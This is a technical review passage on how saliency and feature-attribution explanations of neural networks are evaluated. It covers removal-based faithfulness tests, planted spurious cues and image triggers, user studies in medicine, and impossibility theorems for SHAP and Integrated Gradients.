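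These results are alarming only if ROAR measures faithfulness to the original model, which it may not. Suppose a model uses only the Celsius column of the table that records each temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A correct explanation ranks that column first. But if a tester deletes the column and retrains the model, the new model can learn from the Fahrenheit column and do just as well, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

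Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they remove different fractions of the pixels and expect accuracy to drop once every copy of the information is gone. On artificial data where 4 of 16 features were informative, ROAR did expose the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone. Without retraining, it fell early, as if the ranking had been a good one.

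### Holes that give away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that a retrained network can also learn from the location of the erased pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object and the tester erases it, but the new network can infer the answer from where the pixels are missing. Accuracy stays high, so the test wrongly gives the explanation a poor score.

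To measure how much the shapes of erased areas reveal about an image's class, researchers trained a network only on those shapes, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With areas selected by one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the complete images.

Their remedy is to fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise, so that the gaps are hard to find. The four direct neighbours have weight $1/6$ each and the four diagonal ones $1/12$ each. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve for all the missing values together.

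The choice of filling greatly changed the results. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, which means no agreement. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. With the constant colour, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients had been the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. It was the best in both orders with the new filling. Hooker and colleagues' poor result for SmoothGrad may therefore be partly due to their constant colour.

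The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD ("remove and debias"). Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and more than an hour with ROAR.

Simply blurring a saliency map can improve its score on both ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps without using the model or the image. The blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, although some differences were small. The blur cannot add information about the model, so a better score does not show that a map contains more such information.

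Song and colleagues also erased half of each image at random in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the erased pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Networks can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing block, so ROAR gives better scores to maps that mark compact regions. Blurring might still be a fair improvement if it removes noise from a map, as SmoothGrad aims to do, but noise removal cannot explain this gap, because neither way of erasing pixels used the model.

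This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that smoothing one method's maps was enough to make it perform as well as the best methods on ROAR.

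### Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Other tests reduce faithfulness to a formula. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats attributions as a forecast. If $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ a change subtracted from the input, the forecast is that the output will fall by $\phi^\top I$. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast over many changes:

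$$E_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 for explanations that select a set $R$ of words or other features:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that removing the selected words weakens the prediction, and a low sufficiency score, meaning that those words support the prediction by themselves.

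In the running example at (1, 1), with zero as the baseline, an explanation that selects only $x_1$ has a sufficiency of $1 - f(1, 0) = 0$, the best possible, and a comprehensiveness of $1 - f(0, 1) = 0$, the worst. Both results are right, since $x_1$ is enough to produce the output, but the output stays the same without it.

Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes to the input. If the tester removes one input at a time, the output never falls, so attributions of (0, 0) have an infidelity of 0, while Integrated Gradients' attributions of (1/2, 1/2) have an infidelity of 1/4. If the tester always removes both inputs, the output falls by 1, so (1/2, 1/2) has an infidelity of 0 and (0, 0) has an infidelity of 1.

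Judging an erasure method this way can be circular. A method that scores each feature by erasing it alone always has an infidelity of exactly 0 if the tester also erases one feature at a time and uses the same replacement. That result shows only that the subtraction was correct. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment was circular in the same way.

A milder form of this problem appears in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), which explains a prediction through named concepts such as "yellow beak". ConEx weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when the concept's region is set to zero. The paper's evidence for faithfulness comes partly from perturbation tests, which may favour ConEx over methods that never erase anything. A fairer comparison would fill the erased regions with a replacement that none of the competing methods uses, or test the methods on a model for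 which the importance of each part is known independently.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, come close to this second option with computer-generated birds. Each of 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because they draw the birds themselves, they can leave out a wing without leaving a hole in the image. They also trained their networks on birds with missing parts, counting any species that matched the remaining parts as correct, so an incomplete bird is not an unusual input.

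To test an explanation, they add up the attributions inside each part and compare the result with how much the class score falls when they remove that part. The score for one image is

$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two lists. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformed one averages 0.5. A map that only confuses the two most important of the five parts has $\rho = 0.9$ and scores 0.95.

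They tested 24 combinations of networks and methods, and all of them were weak on this score. The methods often found the important parts but did not reliably identify which mattered more. On average across all the measures, Integrated Gradients did best among the methods that work with any network, although it had done no better than chance on ROAR. The methods' ranking also varied with the kind of network, so a ranking from one kind may not hold for another.

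Hesse and colleagues are right to put "ground truth" in quotation marks, because they estimate each part's importance by removing it alone, which assumes that the parts act separately. The 50 species are drawn from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so two or three parts are often enough to identify a bird. A network could then still identify the bird when any one part is removed, and each part would appear unimportant, like $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (1, 1). Testing on these birds avoids unnatural inputs, but redundant parts can still make the importance estimates wrong.

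### One breast MRI classifier, several verdicts

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the design of a test can matter in practice by keeping the model fixed and varying the test. Their model was a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They computed deletion curves on 116 test scans and filled the removed patches in four ways. The first two fillings were black and white, both values far outside the normal range of the scans. The third was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves a patch out of the transformer's calculation, as Jain and colleagues had done with photographs.

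The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better, for a random ranking and three of the methods. HiResCAM is a variant of GradCAM. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with a transformer's attention weights, which set how much each patch's representation depends on the other patches.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
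| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When tested with black patches, none of the three methods beats a random ranking, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When tested with attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. The results probably differ because black patches are so unlike the model's usual input that they sharply reduce its confidence wherever they are placed.

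The ranking of GradCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also depends on the test. GradCAM does better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout does better on deletion when only the first 30% of steps are counted (0.110 against 0.117). Poolpol and colleagues present this as a change of ranking, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the study does not establish which method is better on either test. The change in the distance from random is much stronger evidence that test design matters.

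A third choice is what the map should explain. GradCAM explains a chosen class, while a map of the transformer's attention is the same for every class. To make the two comparable, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the GradCAM maps over the three classes. GradCAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer, so part of its lead had come from explaining a specific class.

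The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. This low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should describe a poor model as accurately as a good one. However, the methods may rank differently on a stronger model.

### What does a passed test establish?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts would remain even with perfect measurements. They built a four-feature model in which removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They scored three lists of attributions, using single removals for infidelity and the two highest-ranked features for the other measures.

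| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The first list ranks best on infidelity because it repeats the results of the single removals, but it ranks last on the other two measures.

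Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures of faithfulness in a common form, which separates the altered inputs that a tester tries, the response that counts as favourable, and the way the results are combined. They argue that the measures can disagree because the idea of faithfulness leaves open what to test, rather than because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness or measure the same quantity with different errors. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a list of highlighted words can be read as more than one claim. It could mean that the prediction needs these words or that these words are enough for it, and each reading calls for a different test.

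This argument is persuasive for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which clearly measure different things. It is less persuasive for the black patches in the MRI study, where the filling itself seems to have distorted the result. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of replacement can introduce measurement error in some settings.

A passed test therefore supports a narrow conclusion, which one should state in full. GradCAM's deletion area of 0.336, against 0.512 for random, means that removing the patches it ranks highest lowers this MRI classifier's confidence faster than removing random ones, on average over the test scans. A doctor cannot infer from this result that the map for a particular patient is right, or that the highlighted patches would be enough for the diagnosis. The result also doesn't show that those patches contain a lesion, because if the model relied on an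 irrelevant feature of the scans, a faithful map would highlight that feature. Passing the randomisation test supports even less. It shows only that the map depends on the trained weights or is noisy.

An explanation's purpose can help decide which test it should pass. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the model's inputs. They argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualified, because the stated reasons are meant to tell applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows this, but the Wells Fargo researchers' own illustration uses a more favourable profile.

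The choice of reasons is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to the short history and the high use of credit, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

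Shanklin and colleagues show that one can define a faithfulness measure that always ranks the procedure's choice of reasons first. A test that changes one factor at a time would reject the same notice. But that test also fails if two factors are bad and either alone is enough to trigger the penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and neither would appear among the reasons.

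## Do these explanations help people find a model's faults?

Suppose a model learns to detect cancer from X-rays that come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and only the cancer centre stamps the time in a corner. The model may learn to look for the stamp. The stamp would then be a spurious feature, one the model uses although it has no real bearing on the task. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why developers inspect saliency maps. On ordinary data, however, nobody knows what faults a model has, so an unremarkable map may mean that the model is sound or that the method missed a fault. Several teams have therefore planted a fault and checked whether explanations reveal it.

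### Cues that the model must use

A model may ignore a watermark added to some photographs if they contain enough other evidence of their class. Zhou and colleagues removed that evidence by taking photographs of two similar bird species at a time and assigning each photograph to one of two classes at random. They then altered every photograph in one class by blurring a region, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. The bird no longer helped predict the class, so a network could beat chance only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 were right more than 95% of the time.

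For these networks, almost all the attribution should fall in the region $R$ where the alteration can appear. With $s_i$ as the attribution of pixel $i$, the share that does is

$$\text{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

A random map's score would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers. None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 1. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A pixel inside the region therefore got roughly three times as much attribution as one outside, but almost a third of the total went to pixels that carried no information about the class.

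The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can recognise the unmarked class by its empty corner, but methods such as LIME cover parts of the image, and covering an empty corner does not add a watermark. Fainter alterations were no easier to find than obvious ones, although people need the most help with faint alterations.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a model that must use a known cue and check that their chosen method finds it. This is sensible, but the test has to resemble the suspected fault, because a method that finds watermarks may still miss a change of hue.

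### Faults that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children in one age group, then trained networks to predict age group. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the team repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a network relied on one of these cues, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

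They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using the structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The table shows the results for hand X-rays that contained the cue.

| Method | Tag, faulty network | Tag, normal network | Blur, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
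| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag better for normal networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The maps did much worse with the blurred background, but how much worse is uncertain, because a table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 on what appears to be the same measure.

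A user who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one. For such hand X-rays, the maps of faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the user. On their scale, scores below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most methods' maps did differ. But two normal networks might differ just as much, and a user with only one network has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some explanations may reveal cues the user does not suspect.

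Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a faulty classifier, the median was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about spurious cues. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept the user names affects the model's prediction of a class.

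Someone who already suspects the tag can test it more directly than with a saliency map, by pasting it onto other images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the fault this way. Saliency maps would be most useful for finding cues that nobody suspects yet, but they performed worst at that task.

### Hidden triggers and simple occlusion

Neither of these studies tested occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering one patch of an image at a time, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared it with 15 other attribution methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted triggers in an image network by training it further on altered images. One trigger, a smiley face pasted anywhere in a photograph, made the network label the photograph "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

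The test made the task easier by giving every method images that contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's true position in 100 images, for two networks. They used an edge detector as the baseline, and only occlusion beat it consistently. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods that replace parts of the input did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

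Occlusion suited this task because each trigger was a single compact patch that a square can cover. Casper and colleagues note that it has trouble with very small or very large features and with sets of features. For example, it could miss two smiley faces in one photograph. Still, anyone who proposes a more elaborate method should show that it beats occlusion.

Someone who has no images containing the trigger can still search for inputs that produce the suspicious class. Casper and colleagues tested nine ways of doing this, including feature visualisation. For each method, 100 people looked at the resulting pictures and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. None of the methods worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as giving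 it the texture of jaguar fur. Real faults may be even harder to find, because planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

Studies with people often conflate understanding the model, making correct decisions and trusting the model. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output on new inputs, including its mistakes.

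Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person studied 15 images in three sessions, seeing the model's prediction for each image and, in most groups, a saliency map. After each session they predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training images is

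$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P(\text{correct guess after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct guess after training without maps})}$$

The table gives the overall scores for three tasks. A score of 1 means no benefit. One group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model.

| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
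| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The husky and wolf model relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After the third session, people who had trained with GradCAM predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. SmoothGrad and occlusion also improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. On leaves, which few participants would have known how to classify, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. No method helped with the foxes.

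The success with huskies is consistent with the failures that Adebayo and colleagues found. In the husky study, the background was large and visible in the training images, and people saw many of the model's errors alongside the maps. A map is more likely to expose a fault under those conditions than when the cue is missing from the images or hard to see.

Colin and colleagues also found that standard automatic faithfulness scores did not predict which maps helped people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates two requirements, that an explanation must match the model and that people must be able to learn from it.

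### Where the model responds and what it responds to

In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network mistakes an ox for a dalmatian. A saliency map could correctly mark the animal's body without showing whether its outline, colour or pattern led to the mistake, and covering the body would remove all three at once. *Visual-TCAV* instead measured the contribution of named concepts and found that "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. One could check this by painting over only the spots.

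A map shows which part of the input the model responds to, but not which property of that part matters. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird classifiers, whose heat maps usually mark the head or upper body whatever the species. The maps for different species are almost identical, even if one prediction depends on colour and another on beak shape.

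Colin and colleagues think this is why maps failed with the foxes. Knowing that a model uses the ears does not help a user who can't tell whether their width or their pointedness matters. To test the idea, they measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The maps helped less in tasks where the regions looked more alike. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

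Numerical attributions have a similar gap. At (1, 1), with zero as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2 for both $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so these scores do not show whether one input alone would be enough to produce the output of 1.

### Do people make better decisions?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier's label for an image was right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One heat map came from a program that marks the main object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. Another came from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. The table gives the percentage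 of correct judgments.

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The classifier had mislabeled two thirds of the test images, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated results for unaltered ImageNet images, with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions. A rule that accepted any label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%.

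This is a positive result for heat maps, but the map that did not depend on the classifier produced a similar gain, so the benefit may not have come from information about the classifier. People may have found the object faster or become more cautious about accepting labels.

Similar images helped because people could compare details. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the three lorikeets shown for comparison had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. With dogs, the comparison was often too hard for people who did not know the breeds, and on altered images any explanation tended to make them accept wrong labels. But on unaltered dog photographs, people with similar images were right 82.9% of the time, slightly more often than the confidence rule (81.1%), while people with heat maps did worse than the rule. Among machine-learning researchers, the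 six with similar images scored 76.7% on ImageNet and the five with GradCAM scored 68.0%, but these groups were small.

In medicine, some explanations have improved decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. The system in the earlier *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) names the warning signs it detects and marks where each one is. In an experiment with 4,302 participants, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang found that explanations helped lay people classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal (*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, 2025).

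Other positive results come from designs that favour the explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with a mark on the X-ray. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not test whether the marks helped anyone notice an error. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with GradCAM maps, but they had already read the same scans once without the maps.

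*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports larger experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Participants saw a prediction alone or with similar images, a heat map or text from a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Lay people became more accurate, but according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, this was largely because they deferred to the AI. DHInsights reports that clinicians improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the language model's explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

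The best form of explanation may depend on the user's expertise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations of features in the image than with comparisons to typical examples. Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet. Unlike a lay person, a radiologist can often work out what is wrong at a marked spot on an X-ray.

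### Does trust follow accuracy?

Trust is useful only if people trust correct predictions more than wrong ones. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), an interpretable assistant significantly increased clinicians' confidence in their decisions but not the accuracy of those decisions. The students in Bhusal and colleagues' survey gave higher trust ratings to maps from the less accurate networks.

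*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or named concepts had better support for improving both opinions and decisions.

Saliency maps can also reduce trust in a model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined maps for a model that diagnoses a muscle disease, and complained that the highlighted areas were too broad or in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model. The fault may be in the model, the maps or both, and trust ratings don't show which.

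A study can test whether an explanation protects people from errors only if it includes errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians false diagnoses with several kinds of explanation, and half of the physicians trusted them.

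## What can these explanations not establish about a model?

Integrated Gradients and SHAP attributions cannot, in general, predict how a model's output will change when a feature changes, though people often read them that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For example, more income may not help a loan applicant even if income has a large positive attribution, and removing a watermark may change a prediction even if the watermark's attribution is close to zero. Kumar and colleagues had already given one example, in which a feature has a large positive Shapley value although the score is at its maximum. The theorem shows that misleading cases exist at any test point once the class of possible models is flexible enough.

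It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output at the test point minus the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

When a model has a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution:

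$$\phi = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. Take $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 equally often. The slope at 1 is $2x - 1 = 1$, so raising $x$ a little raises the output. The output at 1 is 0. At the two baseline values it is −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64. Someone who took the minus sign to mean that raising $x$ lowers the output would be wrong.

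### How the proof works

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the forecast as a statistical test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the test point. The user starts from the hypothesis that it rises and uses the attribution to decide whether to reject it. Specificity is the probability of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the output falls. Both are worst-case figures, calculated for the model of each kind that makes the probability lowest.

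Tossing a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2. Always rejecting gives 0 and 1. Any form of guessing gives two numbers that add up to 1, and the theorem states that attributions cannot improve on this:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Two simple models show why. The test point is $x = 1$, the user cares about values between 0.9 and 1.1, and the baseline is 0. The first model outputs $x$ everywhere. The second rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then outputs $2 - x$. Both output 1 at the test point and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method must give both an attribution of 1. But near the test point, the first model's output rises and the second's falls. A rule that rejects the claim "the output rises" with probability $p$ given an attribution of 1 does so for both models, so its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most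 $p$.

The proof builds such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour. It keeps the model unchanged near the test point and alters it farther away, where the baseline lies. In the example, changing the first model's output at 0 from 0 to −4 would raise its attribution from 1 to 5 without changing its output between 0.9 and 1.1. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because adding functions of the other features to the altered function does not change its attribution.

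### What the theorem assumes

The construction alters the model outside the range the user cares about, so the baseline must sometimes fall there. A black image or a sample of training data usually meets this condition. The model class must also contain functions that behave as required near the test point and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any such function.

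For SHAP, the proof covers independent replacement, the version most people use. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional replacement but did not prove one. They also assume features vary continuously, but note that the argument would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

One of their own examples does not strictly meet that last condition. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. A trial either applies a criterion or does not, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The inference is still unsafe, because effects can cancel. Suppose an output is 1 when a trial applies exactly one of two criteria and 0 otherwise. If a trial that applies both is compared with a baseline that applies neither, each criterion has a Shapley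 value of 0, yet dropping either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

Several uses of attributions remain valid despite the theorem. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows the distance can recover the weight. If a lender knows that its model's output either never falls or never rises as income increases, and the baseline income is below the applicant's, a positive attribution shows that the output never falls. Attributions also correctly divide the difference between the output and the baseline output among the features, even when they fail to predict the model's behavior.

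The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for a class of models too simple for the theorem to cover, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of these models whenever the baseline average of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. Their proof omits the average of $X$ itself, so the result requires a baseline with mean zero. With $n = 2$ and the baseline of ±0.8, the signs differ in about 31% of models. With a fixed baseline of 0.8, which also meets the stated condition, they differ in only about 2%.

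### Tests on trained networks

Real networks might not have the problems that the networks in a proof do, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They used five tables of data, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each data set, each with a different random seed. For 20 test inputs per data set, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's output.

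They then checked whether attributions could answer two questions about these recorded outputs. The first was whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, which matters to someone trying to get a better decision. They tried to answer this by comparing the attribution with a threshold. The second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to someone looking for spurious features. For this they used the attribution's absolute value.

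SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but the test used single pixels, which is hard because people usually read a saliency map by region.

The results on the first question also depend on how the experiment turned attributions into advice. For example, if a linear model outputs $2x$ and $x$ averages 0, someone at $x = -1$ has a SHAP value of −2, although raising $x$ would raise the output. The value is negative because this person is below average on a feature that helps. If as many people are below average as above it, the sign gives the right direction to change $x$ only half the time, even for a linear model. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum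 as the baseline than with zero, which was the average in the tables. No one is below the minimum, so the sign then gives the right direction in a linear model.

This weakens the experiment as evidence that attributions contain no useful information. The experiment is still good evidence against a common way of using them, since Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses SHAP and Integrated Gradients this way. This does not affect the theorem, because it allows the user to take the test point and baseline into account.

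### Small changes and direct queries

The gradient is sufficient for small enough changes to the input, because it depends only on the model's behavior near the test point. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can distinguish models that respond to a tiny change from models that barely respond, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing at this task.

In the running example, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero. This correctly predicts what happens if $x_1$ changes, since lowering $x_1$ all the way to 0 leaves the output at 1, though it seemed to fail as an explanation of what had produced the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give $x_1$ a share of 1/2, even though lowering it to 0 has no effect on the output. At (0.49, 0.49), the gradient is 1, but this is correct only until $x_1$ has risen by 0.02. How small a change must be for the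 gradient to predict its effect depends on the model, and the gradient alone doesn't show it.

For larger changes, the user can make the change and run the model. Whether another €5,000 of income would have secured a loan takes one query. Checking that no change within a range matters takes more, but random sampling works if there is a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. Suppose the user considers raising the feature by at most $\delta$, and that somewhere in this range the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$. It must then also have moved, by a smaller amount, across a stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$ around that place. The chance that at least one of $n$ random queries falls in this stretch is

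$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

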